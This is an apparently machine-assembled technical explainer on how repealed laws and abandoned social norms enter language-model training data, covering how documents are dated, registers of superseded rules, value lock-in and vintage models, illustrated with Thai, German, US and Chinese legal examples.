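# Finding and Reweighting Training Data Produced Under Superseded Laws and Social Norms

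## How superseded laws and norms enter training data

Language models learn from text that people wrote over many decades. Much of it takes for granted laws that legislatures have since repealed, or social norms that most people have given up. A model trained on it can give an answer that is no longer right. It can also make the opposite mistake and apply a current rule to an old dispute.

In 2014 the Supreme Court of Thailand refused a woman's claim to her late sister's old-age lump sum from the country's Social Security Fund. The insured sister had left no spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary, but the 1999 text of section 77 quater of the Social Security Act did not list siblings among the heirs who could receive the money. The 2015 text adds siblings and grandparents when no closer heir exists. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark of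 1,670 items from Thai court decisions, tested one language model on this case with each text in turn. The model answered no with the 1999 text, as the court had, but put the surviving sister first in line with the 2015 text.

Each text is correct for its own period. Lawyers call the version of a rule that applied on a given date the law in force. A regime is the set of laws or social norms in effect in one place over one period, and the two versions here belong to different regimes. A law or norm is superseded once a legislature has replaced or repealed it, a court has overruled it, or people in the place concerned have generally abandoned it. The Thai case is not rare, since up to 67% of decisions, depending on the court, cite law that has since changed. Changes in norms are less well documented, because legislatures publish dated amendments but no gazette records the year in which a country's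 employers stopped expecting women to resign when they married.

### From web page to trained model

Developers build a language model in stages, and a document's date can be lost at almost any of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient guide because it documents all the stages for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

In the first stage, collection, most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages downloaded by automated programs. Ettinger and colleagues drew on 104 of its releases, and *CuraWeb* (2026), a newer English dataset, pools releases from 2013 to 2024. The archive records when a program downloaded a page, which is a poor guide to when the text was written. In *DHPLT*, a collection of web text in 41 languages, Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026) treat the download date only as an upper bound, because text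 downloaded in 2015 may be much older. They also do not trust the publication dates that some pages carry, because a page published in 2024 can contain text from 2001.

Software then strips each page down to its main text. This removes headers and footers, and can also remove a dateline or a "last updated" notice. Filtering then removes most of the collection. The Olmo developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules against spam, odd lengths, repetition and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

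Removing duplicates can discard evidence of when a text was written. From each cluster of nearly identical documents, the Olmo developers kept the copy with the most recent download date. If a site republished an old statute in 2024, the surviving copy has a 2024 date, and the earlier dates, which were closer to the time of writing, are lost. The original and amended versions of a long statute may also differ by a single clause, so a filter of this kind could treat them as duplicates and keep the one downloaded last, which might be the obsolete version on an unmaintained site.

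Developers next mix the data, setting each document's weight, or how much it counts in training. They do this by sampling the document more or less often or by multiplying its loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 tiers of quality. They dropped the poorest pages and repeated the best up to seven times. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a fully documented training run for a small model, gave each source a share proportional to its size. *K2-V2* (2025) set weights by the number of copies found of each document, from three times the normal weight for two to five copies to ten times for more than a thousand. None of these methods takes a document's age into account, and the *K2-V2* rule gives extra weight to an old text that many sites have copied.

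In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The *OPEN-1B* developers joined documents end to end, with a separator between them, and cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. A long court judgment spans several windows. The date at its start may fall in a different window from the ruling, and the model then learns the ruling without the date.

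Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. These examples are recent and can change how a model talks about moral questions, but separate tests are needed to tell whether the older values persist despite that change.

Developers can filter legal text by whether it is still in force. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes the base model behind the Alice assistant. For the legal portion of the training data, the model's developers classified documents by jurisdiction, area of law and rank in the hierarchy of legal acts, identified repealed provisions, and excluded acts no longer in force. In a small trial run, training on the finished legal corpus together with synthetic material raised the score on an expert law test by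 5 percentage points. That gain reflects all of these steps combined, so it doesn't show how much removing repealed law contributed. The method also depends on an official record of what is in force, and no such record exists for social norms.

### Rules in text and rules in decisions

Superseded laws and norms enter training data in two forms. The more visible form is text that states or presupposes a rule. Statute books and law-school textbooks state rules outright, while an old advice column that tells a bride how to hand in her notice presupposes that women leave their jobs when they marry.

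The other form is the labelled decision, a record that pairs the facts of a case with an outcome, such as a court judgment. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, assembled 51,956 Chinese civil judgments, half decided under the Civil Code of 2021 and half under the statutes it replaced, and paired the facts and claims in each with the provisions the court had cited. Loan and hiring files have the same structure. A US bank's files from before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, may contain no statement about women. A search for outdated statements would then miss the old rule, because it appears only in the pattern of approvals and refusals.

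For decisions, a little notation makes the problem precise. Let x stand for the facts of a case and y for the outcome. The data then follow a joint distribution that splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes which cases turn up, and P(y | x) describes the correct outcome for a given case. Either can change over time.

A change in P(x) alone is an input change. A model may perform poorly on the unfamiliar input, but what it learned about the old cases remains true. Web text undergoes such changes constantly. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found that documents in three large web datasets grew longer between 2013 and the 2020s, and that their mix of topics moved steadily further from its starting point. Some of this came from a change in data collection rather than in how people write. Common Crawl widened its coverage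 around 2017, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one dataset and tripled in another.

A change in P(y | x) is an answer change, meaning that the same facts now call for a different outcome. Statisticians call this concept drift or concept shift. In the Thai case, if the dead woman, the missing heirs and the sister stay the same but the events move to a date after the amendment, the answer changes from "no" to "yes". *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students have learned, describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what a supervised model tries to estimate. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), it can arise where people define the classes relative to some frame of reference. "Lawful" and "acceptable" are such classes, since they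 are defined relative to a regime.

Textbook definitions of concept drift hold P(x), the mix of cases, fixed, but legal change usually alters it too. Once siblings could inherit the lump sum, more of them presumably applied for it. Even so, old records are misleading because the correct answer for the same case has changed, and collecting a more representative sample of cases will not fix that.

Adding the date of the events, d, to the input resolves the contradiction in principle, because P(y | x, d) can favour "no" for 2014 and "yes" for 2016. If a pipeline discards d, the two records seem to give conflicting answers to the same question, and the model's prediction depends on their relative weights in training. Suppose that a share w of the total weight on these facts comes from the old regime, where the answer is always "no", and the rest comes from the new regime, where it is always "yes".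 A model that minimises average logarithmic loss will give "yes" a probability of 1 − w.

### Why the older answer can outweigh the newer one

A rule that stood for thirty years leaves thirty years of judgments, textbooks and forum posts. If its replacement is three years old and people write about both at the same rate, w is 30/33, and the model gives the current answer a probability of about 9%. Real rates vary, because the web has grown, which favours newer text, but older documents have had more time to be copied and cited.

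*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) measured that second effect in medicine. It counted how often the titles of systematic reviews, which pool the evidence on a clinical question, appeared in Dolma, the open dataset used to train an earlier Olmo model. Mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Nobody has published the same count for statutes, but the mechanism should apply to them too.

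New text also seldom cancels old text. When a law is amended, new pages appear on the web, but the earlier commentary stays up, usually with nothing to show that it is no longer valid. In one experiment in *The Future of Facts* (2026), researchers rewrote every training sentence about an invented fact to give a new answer, a more complete change than any real update makes. The model stopped producing the old answer, but when asked about each answer, it still accepted both the old and the new one as correct.

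Superseded text in training data is a different problem from a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested the cutoff problem with German amendments too recent for the models' training data. In one question, set in February 2025, a tenant objects by email to a notice of termination. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the German Civil Code required a signed written objection, but an email has been enough since then. Reweighting can't help a model whose data stops before the change; it needs newer data or access to the statute when it answers. Cutoff dates can also differ between sources in the same dataset. The web pages in Olmo 3 extend to December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia stops at March 2023, so for a law amended in between, the encyclopedia articles all describe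 the old version.

When a law or norm has been superseded, the training data usually already contains the newer material. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) showed this for changes of office holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive. In four open models, they isolated cases where the model could produce the newer name but ranked the older one higher. These made up 4 to 10% of the changes for which the model could produce the newer name, depending on the model. When the question included a date, the models gave the newer name in 61 to 81% of these cases. The researchers suspect that the older names rank higher because the models saw them more in training, but they tested this only indirectly.

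The direct evidence for law is thinner. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three commercial assistants on 60 Indian contract cases. The assistants were right 80 to 100% of the time on contract formation, but 50 to 70% of the time on ten cases about specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract. A 2018 amendment had changed specific performance from a discretionary remedy into something close to a right. John and colleagues propose that the mass of earlier judgments outweighs the amendment, which they call "precedent overfitting". Ten cases are too few to establish this, and the researchers could not inspect the training data. One of the assistants also searches the live web, so its errors may not come from training.

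On the Chinese judgments, models favored the new law instead. Huang and colleagues found that nine models scored above 70% on cases under the Civil Code and below 25% on cases under the earlier statutes, mostly because they applied the new code to old events, even though the earlier statutes had the longer history. A national code that replaces several statutes at once probably attracts far more writing than an amendment to one section of one act, which would explain the difference, though no one has counted. With both the Chinese judgments and the office holders, models have a default answer that follows the date of the events poorly, and whether that default is the old rule or the new one depends on which has more text in the training data.

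To correct that balance, developers must first decide which laws and norms count as superseded, and where. They then have to date their documents, look for breaks in the text where no official record supplies a date, and separate documents that assert an old rule from those that only report it. They can then change the weights or labels and test whether the model's answers have changed.

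## Deciding which laws and norms count as superseded

Official bodies end legal rules regardless of public opinion, but deciding when a social norm ended takes evidence and judgement. A developer can record both rules and norms in a register, with the start and end dates of each.

### How legal rules end

Legislatures end most rules by rewriting part of a law (amendment) or removing it (repeal). Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 55% of the 1,031 acts Thailand's Parliament has passed since 2002 amended or repealed an earlier one. They also sorted court decisions by the most heavily changed law each one cited. At the Supreme Court, 56% of decisions cited law that Parliament later amended and 11% cited law since repealed. At the Constitutional Court, the figures were 3% and 60%, mainly because Thailand replaced its constitution in 2007 and 2017.

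Courts can also end rules. When a court overrules an earlier decision, it rejects a rule that the decision laid down. The statutes stay the same, so a register compiled only from legislation would miss the change. A court or another authority can also annul an act, which means declaring it void, often as if it had never been valid. Suppose a ministry issued a regulation in 2010, and in 2015 a court annulled it with effect from the day it was issued. An article from 2012 correctly described the rule people were then obeying, but the law now treats the regulation as never having applied. The register therefore needs both the date of the ruling and the date from which it takes effect.

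Other rules expire without being repealed. The US federal ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" ended in September 2004 because the 1994 act that created it set it to expire after ten years. A program that searches only for repealing acts would miss this change.

After any of these endings, the old law may still govern old facts. Under section 16 of the United Kingdom's *Interpretation Act 1978*, a repeal does not affect what people did under the old law, the rights and liabilities they acquired, the penalties they incurred, or any legal proceedings about these, unless the repealing act shows a contrary intention. Someone who committed an offence a week before its repeal can still face prosecution afterwards. The date of the facts therefore matters more than the date of the document, and a judgment from 2026 may be right to apply a statute that Parliament repealed in 2020.

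The same Act has two more rules that can mislead anyone compiling dates. Under section 17, a replaced Act stays in force until the new provisions start to apply, which can be long after Parliament passes them. Under section 15, repealing a repeal does not revive the original law unless Parliament adds words to do so. Other countries have their own defaults. Specialists in legal data have long kept such dates separate. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) points to LegalRuleML, a format for encoding legal rules that has separate fields for when a rule is in force, when it has effect and when it applies.

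### Rule changes and wording changes

An official "superseded" label is not enough to show that a rule has changed, because the label applies to a version of the text, and a new version may leave the rule the same in practice. For example, the British government's legislation site marks its April 2019 version of section 16 as superseded, but the protection for things done under a repealed law reads the same in the March 2025 version.

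Two Thai amendments show the difference between a wording change and a rule change. Section 1533 of the Civil and Commercial Code used to divide marital property equally between "the man and the woman" on divorce. Since 2025 it has divided the property between "each spouse". This is a wording change, because both texts lead to the same answer in a 2014 case about whether a divorcing couple should split two plots of land. Section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act protected people who had acquired rights from a debtor in good faith, and for value, before the bankruptcy petition. The 1941 text protected them from "the two preceding sections", 114 and 115, while the 1999 text mentions only section 115. In a 1996 case, a court had revoked a sale under section 114, and the buyer's standing to pay off the debtor's creditors depended on that protection. The amendment reverses the answer in that case, so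 it is a rule change.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues sorted 759 questions about amended law in this way. The amendment changed the relevant rule in 428 of them and only the wording in 331. Treating every amendment as supersession would have mislabelled 44% of the questions. They also tested whether the size of an edit gives the difference away, using the distance

d(a, b) = 1 − |T(a) ∩ T(b)| / |T(a) ∪ T(b)|

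where T(x) is the set of three-character sequences in text x. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with no sequence in common have a distance of 1. The median was 0.34 for rule changes and 0.10 for wording changes. Size is therefore a useful hint about which amendments to check first, but even small rule changes lowered models' scores, and a cut-off on d would risk missing edits like the one to section 116.

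Whether a law counts as superseded also depends on the question being asked. Section 1533 changed as part of Thailand's marriage equality reform. For two women divorcing in 2026, the answer does differ from the old one, because other amended sections now allow them to marry. A register should therefore describe rules, such as "only a man and a woman may marry", and attach section numbers to them. A list of amended sections would not distinguish a change in who may marry from a minor edit to pronouns.

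### Choosing a test for norms

To date the end of a norm, a developer has to pick an observable sign that people have generally abandoned it, and the choice can move the date by decades. For example, the US Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans on marriage between Black and white Americans in 1967, in *Loving v. Virginia*. In Gallup's polls, approval of such marriages was about 20% the following year, still only 48% in 1991, and 64% in 1997. Using majority approval instead of the ruling would therefore move the end of the norm against these marriages from 1967 to the 1990s.

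Repeated surveys are the most direct evidence that a norm has been superseded, because comparable samples answer the same question in different years. A majority is an arbitrary threshold, though, and opinion tends to shift gradually. It can also reverse, as surveyed values in some countries have. National figures hide differences between regions and generations, and nobody polled the public about most norms. A cautious compiler would wait until two consecutive surveys show a majority against a norm, then record its end as a range of years.

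Professional codes have exact dates and a named authority. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classing homosexuality as a mental disorder in December 1973, and the World Health Organization did the same in 1990. But through the 1990s, more than half of respondents to the US General Social Survey still called sex between two adults of the same sex "always wrong". The Association's decision is therefore a good basis for labelling American psychiatry textbooks, but not newspapers.

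Anti-discrimination laws are also dated and public, but they cover only certain characteristics in certain settings, such as work and housing. Ireland lifted its ban on married women in the civil service in 1973. That date marks the end of an official rule, but it doesn't establish when families and private employers stopped expecting wives to stay at home. Legislatures sometimes pass laws to change public opinion, and sometimes act long after it has changed.

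Where surveys and codes don't show when a norm faded, historians and sociologists can often estimate the date. But two experts may name different decades, and their own views affect which norms they consider abandoned. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) discusses sexual harassment, where the #MeToo movement challenged conduct that many people had long treated as acceptable. Men and women still judge online harassment differently, so any fixed definition will match some people's judgments and conflict with others'. The paper adds that movements with little press coverage may leave hardly any trace in the training text, which is a problem for experts as well as models.

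Some changes are temporary. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) gives the example of large-scale lockdowns, which had seemed unacceptable outside war or criminal punishment before many people came to regard them as a moral necessity. None of the four criteria handles every case. Surveys are the best starting point for norms held by the general public, and codes are the best starting point for norms within a profession. Anti-discrimination law is better for supporting a date than for setting one. Expert estimates can fill gaps if the register records how far the experts disagreed.

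### A legal reversal: abortion in the United States

Law can also reverse, making newer text more outdated than older text. In *Roe v. Wade* (January 1973), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a right to abortion, which made most state bans unenforceable. In 1992, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* kept the core of the right but replaced *Roe*'s trimester-based test with a test of whether a law placed an "undue burden" on the woman. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overruled both decisions in June 2022. A constitutional law textbook from 2015 therefore states a superseded rule, while a legal treatise from 1965 that mentions no federal right to abortion is closer to current law.

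A register needs at least two entries for the federal right to abortion, one for 1973 to 1992 and one for 1992 to 2022, because the legal test changed in 1992. Each entry must list the jurisdiction as the United States (federal) and name the decision that ended the test it records. The register must also show that no single national rule replaced the right. The law has varied by state since Dobbs, so every state needs its own entries.

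Those state entries can't be filled in by assuming that the pre-1973 laws came back. Roe had made the old state bans unenforceable but had not repealed them. Arizona's supreme court held in April 2024 that a ban from 1864 was enforceable, and the legislature repealed it the next month. Wisconsin's supreme court ruled in 2025 that later statutes had already repealed the state's 1849 ban by implication. Until that ruling, the Wisconsin law's end date was uncertain.

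Opinion on abortion needs a separate entry from the law, because majority opinion stayed the same when Dobbs reversed the legal rule. In Pew Research Center polls, about six in ten Americans said that abortion should be legal in all or most cases, both shortly before Dobbs and after it.

### Does favouring the present lock in present values?

Even if a developer's register is sound, a critic can object that using it to give current norms more weight will make the model hold its users to the values of the 2020s, including any that later generations will regard as serious mistakes. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) developed this worry into a research programme. Language models learn values from contemporary text and ratings, blind spots included, and experiments have found that opinionated models shift their users' views. If models repeat present values to millions of people,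 a society may stop making the kind of moral progress that corrected past errors such as slavery, a condition known as value lock-in. The paper concludes that a model should learn how values change as well as what they currently are.

Their argument is about training assistants on people's current preferences, but it also applies to weighting training data. A developer in 1750 who gave extra weight to prevailing opinion would have strengthened the case for slavery. Old text is also evidence of how opinion changed, which a developer loses by removing it.

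*ProgressGym* collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. It further trained two sizes of the Llama 3 model on the text of each century, producing 18 models to stand in for people from the 13th to the 21st century. Each model was scored on 19 dimensions based on its answers to 5,104 moral questions. A second model then had to track the values of each century in turn, predict later values, or take part in a feedback loop in which it and the simulated people influenced each other.

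The team compared two strategies. Following retrains the model on each century's preferences as they arrive, while extrapolation forecasts the next preferences from the trend and trains on those. For example, if a century's preferred answer to a question is coded as +1 or −1, and the preference moved from −1 to +1 in the latest century, a straight-line forecast for the next is 2(1) − (−1) = 3. The training data then includes the latest preference three times. Extrapolation in effect reweights data towards the future. A more elaborate version fits a curve through three centuries and forecasts two centuries ahead.

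The team tried both strategies with two standard training methods, RLHF and DPO. RLHF first trains a separate model to predict people's ratings, while DPO learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the best score for each combination, using the curved forecast for extrapolation. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Following, RLHF | Following, DPO | Extrapolation, RLHF | Extrapolation, DPO |
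|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track current values | 4.28 | 7.03 | 6.75 | 6.68 |
| Anticipate later values | 23.25 | 31.68 | 29.49 | 30.07 |
| Feedback loop | 38.65 | 36.65 | failed | 38.96 |

Simple following with DPO did best at tracking values and, surprisingly, at anticipating them. Extrapolation did best only in the feedback loop, and by a very small margin. In that loop, extrapolation with RLHF damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. The team calls the results exploratory.

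ProgressGym is better evidence that the question can be studied than that any method answers it. More than 99% of its documents are in English. Its century models began as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and ProgressGym reports that they reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. The scoring on the last two tasks also rewards closeness to later centuries, so it treats later values as better and would count the abandonment of a good norm as progress.

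Later work has concentrated on the feedback loop. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled one AI system advising N − 1 people, each trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The system learns from their beliefs and gives back a summary, which they mistake for independent evidence. If the system trusts each person to degree λ₁ and each person trusts it to degree λ₂, the group is certain to miss the truth whenever

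(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough. The evidence from real use is weaker. In 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models, the range of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages narrowed over time for GPT-4 but widened for GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward when new versions arrived, though something else may have changed on the same dates.

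Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put time into the model explicitly. Social conditions drift at speed v. Users learn from their surroundings at rate w, the assistant pulls them towards its record of their past values with strength α, and it updates that record at rate λ. In the long run users lag behind conditions by

lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

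At the paper's default settings (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40v, twice what it would be if the assistant had no influence. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 24v. In this model, stale information causes the lock-in and fresher information reduces it, which counts against leaving old norms at full weight. But the model assumes that current conditions define the best values, so it can't represent the critic's main fear, that present norms are wrong. Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that influences its user less when the user departs from society's norms. To build it, a developer would first have to measure society's current norms, which is also the difficulty in compiling a register of norms.

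Leaving the data alone is also a choice. Bender and colleagues trace how each step of collection favours some people's views. The developers of GPT-2 gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, when 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Models trained on such a collection and rarely updated can produce what Bender and colleagues call "value-lock", in which older and less inclusive views persist because the technology keeps repeating them. The rules for removing duplicates and repeating popular text, described earlier, also determine how much old opinion a model is trained on. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* argues that any fixed choice of morality treats one moment's values as universal. This objection also applies to using a web crawl unchanged.

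The objection has little force against updating law. A tenant who asks whether they can validly object by email needs the current rule, and can learn it without endorsing it. The objection has more force against reweighting norms. It is a reason to keep old text with its dates attached, to record that a norm changed without scoring the change as an improvement, and to reopen entries when new surveys arrive.

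### What a register should contain

Seven fields cover the cases above. The table fills them in for an amended statute, an overruled constitutional right and an abandoned norm.

| Field | Thai Bankruptcy Act, section 116 | US right to abortion after Casey | US norm against interracial marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Good-faith buyers have protection from sections 114 and 115 | States may not place an undue burden on abortion before viability | Black and white people should not marry each other |
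| Place | Thailand | United States, federal | United States, national |
| Start date | 1941 | 29 June 1992 | Unknown; before polling began in 1958 |
| End date | 1999 | 24 June 2022 | Between 1991 and 1997 |
| Kind of change | Amendment; rule change | Overruling; rule change | Gradual abandonment |
| Authority | Amending act of 1999 | *Dobbs v. Jackson* | Gallup polls; majority test |
| Confidence | High | High | Medium |

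A working register would replace the Thai years with exact dates from the Royal Gazette and attach any transitional rule to the end date, so that old facts are still matched to the old law. When it records the kind of change, the register should also distinguish full replacement from partial revision. The index of internet technical standards does this by listing the documents a new one "obsoletes" separately from those it "updates".

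The register needs a confidence field because a missing entry can do more harm than having no register. Shah and colleagues used that index to test language models that check whether an answer cites a replaced document. Given only the texts of the old and new documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. The researchers then added a record from which they had deleted the relevant replacements, so that it listed the old documents as in force. With this record, Gemini caught 1 and GPT-5.5 caught 9. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. An explicit warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for both models. If a compiler has not checked whether a rule is still in force, the entry should state that.

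## Dating documents and matching them to the law in force

A register gives the dates on which rules and norms ended. To use it, a developer also needs a date for each document. Most legal documents cite the provisions they rely on, so a program can get an extra clue by comparing those provisions with today's law.

### The dates a document can carry

Suppose a lawyer wrote a guide to tenancy law in 1928, a publisher reprinted it with a new preface in 1965, a library scanned it in 2009, and Common Crawl downloaded the scan in 2023. All four dates are accurate, but only the first indicates which law the guide describes. A court judgment also has the date of the facts, which may be years before the ruling.

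| Date | Where to find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Preface; latest event or law mentioned; comparison with dated versions | Often missing; a revised work has several |
| Publication | Title page; library catalogue; web page metadata | Catalogues may list a journal under the year it began |
| Reprinting | Publisher's imprint; later prefaces; editors' notes | New notes can sit inside an old text |
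| Download | Web archive's records | Gives only the latest possible date of writing |
| Law relied on | Date of the facts or of the decision | Old law can govern a recent judgment |

For social norms, the date of writing is the one to compare with the register. An old advice column cites no statute, so a developer has little else to go on. If no source gives the date of writing, the developer can at least bracket it:

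latest past event mentioned ≤ date of writing ≤ earliest download

A page that describes a 2018 amendment and first appears in a 2020 download must date from between 2018 and 2020. Deduplication that keeps only the most recent copy, as in Olmo 3, discards the earlier downloads and so widens the range of possible dates.

Comparing an undated document with dated versions of the same text can narrow down its date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) did this for copies of Wikipedia articles in training datasets. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and searched the datasets for similar documents. They then calculated the edit distance between each document and every version, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. If the smallest distance was under 20% of the document's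 length, they gave the document the date of that version. The same method should work for an undated copy of a statute if its dated versions have been kept.

Superficial clues are much less reliable. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted to train a model on Chinese books composed before 1840, but the available collections had no publication dates. Liu initially assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty (502 to 557). The resulting corpus effectively ended in 1644 but also contained twentieth-century material.

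For the second attempt, a language model classified 9,643 books from their titles, catalogue categories, lengths and first 160 characters, and marked 825 of them as impossible to date. Further rules dropped books with several late reign names or citations of modern scholars, and deleted individual paragraphs containing such markers. A search of the finished corpus for the same markers found almost nothing, but this confirmed only that the rules had run. Liu then searched for markers the rules had not used and found at least four books apparently composed after 1840, 14 prefaces from the 1840s, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Anyone who filters a corpus by date should reserve some markers for this kind of check.

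### Stated and effective cutoffs

Dating errors affect what a model knows. *Dated Data*, by Cheng and colleagues, introduced the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches a model's knowledge. Users previously had to rely on the single cutoff date that a developer reported, but one model can have a different effective cutoff for each source.

To find it, the researchers measured perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts a text better. For each month they took the first 512 tokens of every article's version from that month, calculated the model's perplexity on each, and averaged the results after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5%. They then put the monthly averages p(m) on a scale from 0 to 1:

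r(m) = (p(m) − min p) / (max p − min p)

The effective cutoff is the month in which r(m) reaches 0.

Models trained on the Pile, an open dataset that repeats a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, clearly matched Wikipedia versions from that month best. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from the middle of 2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. Cheng and colleagues traced the mismatch to the large amount of old text in new releases of Common Crawl and to deduplication that missed many copies with only slight differences.

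When the developers of Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, removed the repeated Wikipedia articles, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. The extra copies of the newest version had been keeping the model up to date.

*Dated Data* uses tax law to illustrate the danger, but its experiments cover only Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. The results became inconsistent with only 50 documents, so extending the method to law would require dated versions of many provisions. The method might therefore work for a large code, but not for a single section. It also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which many commercial developers do not provide.

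Newer work avoids that requirement by asking models about dated events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that Grok 4's answers stayed accurate for events from early 2021 to late 2024. Accuracy then dropped as refusals rose sharply, which suggests a cutoff in late 2024. But developers can train a model to decline questions about recent events, so a refusal doesn't prove the information was missing from its training data. A single cutoff date estimated from news events also reveals little about which version of a statute the model learned.

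### Vintage models as a test of dating

A vintage model, trained only on text from before a chosen date, is a stricter test of document dating. If its output includes facts about later events, some of its training documents must have the wrong date or contain later additions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the tokens came from digitised books in Harvard's libraries.

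Scanned books contain text added by later owners and editors, so the team filtered out library stamps such as "Harvard College Library", catalogue numbers, notes about donors, web addresses, publishers' details and editors' credits. Post-training could also have introduced modern material, so the team built the model's sample answers from words in the historical passages, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

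To check the cutoff, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They measured how poorly the model predicted each event's description and year, in bits per byte:

BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens in a text. A higher score means that the model gave the text a lower probability. Measured in bits per byte, TypewriterLM's average rose from 1.24 for descriptions of events before its cutoff to 1.60 for later ones. The scores of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed fairly flat across the centuries.

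The rise shows that most of the corpus respects the cutoff, but a few misdated volumes would barely change an average. The team therefore also tested TypewriterLM on 1,744 events that a modern model could identify, asking what each event was and when it happened. One version gave a correct year and further correct details for 6.2% of events before the cutoff and 0.1% of those after it, or about one event in 1,168. That low figure is only weakly reassuring, because if the model recalled leaked events at the same 6.2% rate, one correct answer would point to about 16 leaked events.

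TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the likely sources of these leaks to volumes of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, and the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The catalogue dated every volume by the first year of its series. This error is a particular risk for legal collections, because law reports, official gazettes and annual volumes of statutes are all published in series.

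Talkie, a larger vintage model with 13 billion parameters, has the same problem. Its cutoff is 1930, but Luo and colleagues report that it can name Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, as the US president in 1936.

Liu found a similar limit to measures of surprise. The test used year-by-year histories compiled after 1840. The ratio of the vintage model's surprise score to a modern model's was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The increase was gradual and began before 1840, because the main court chronicles in the corpus end in 1820. None of the tests on the model revealed the late books and notes that the search of the corpus had found. Developers therefore need to check the documents as well as the model. Later social values can leak in too, as Luo and colleagues warn, and a quiz about events would not detect them.

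### From a citation to the version in force

For legal documents, citations provide a way to check whether the law has changed. The Thai case about the sister's claim to a lump sum shows the steps:

1. Extract the citation, "section 77 quater of the Social Security Act", from the 2014 decision.
2. Resolve it, which means linking it to that section in a database of statutes.
3. Look up the version in force on the relevant date, which is the 1999 text.
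4. Compare it with today's version, the 2015 text.
5. Flag the decision, because the two texts differ.

Legal citations are hard to extract and resolve because lawyers abbreviate them. For example, "§ 2 Abs. 1 Nr. 1, Nr. 7, Abs. 2 UrhG" refers to three separate provisions of the German Copyright Act, and the second and third take their missing parts from the first. *Bundesrecht* (Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for citations of German federal law that parses each citation, writes out every provision in a standard form, and looks up its text. The standard form matters because courts write the same citation in many ways. In a test on variants from German judgments, matching the raw strings found 0.2% of the pairs that referred to the same provision, while matching the standard forms found 99%.

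The researchers checked 433 resolved provisions by hand, and 409 (94.5%) were correct. All 98 references to whole sections were correct, but only 75 of 90 references to single sentences were, because lists inside a paragraph caused sentences to be miscounted. The full process takes about 33 microseconds per citation on a laptop, or about half a minute per million.

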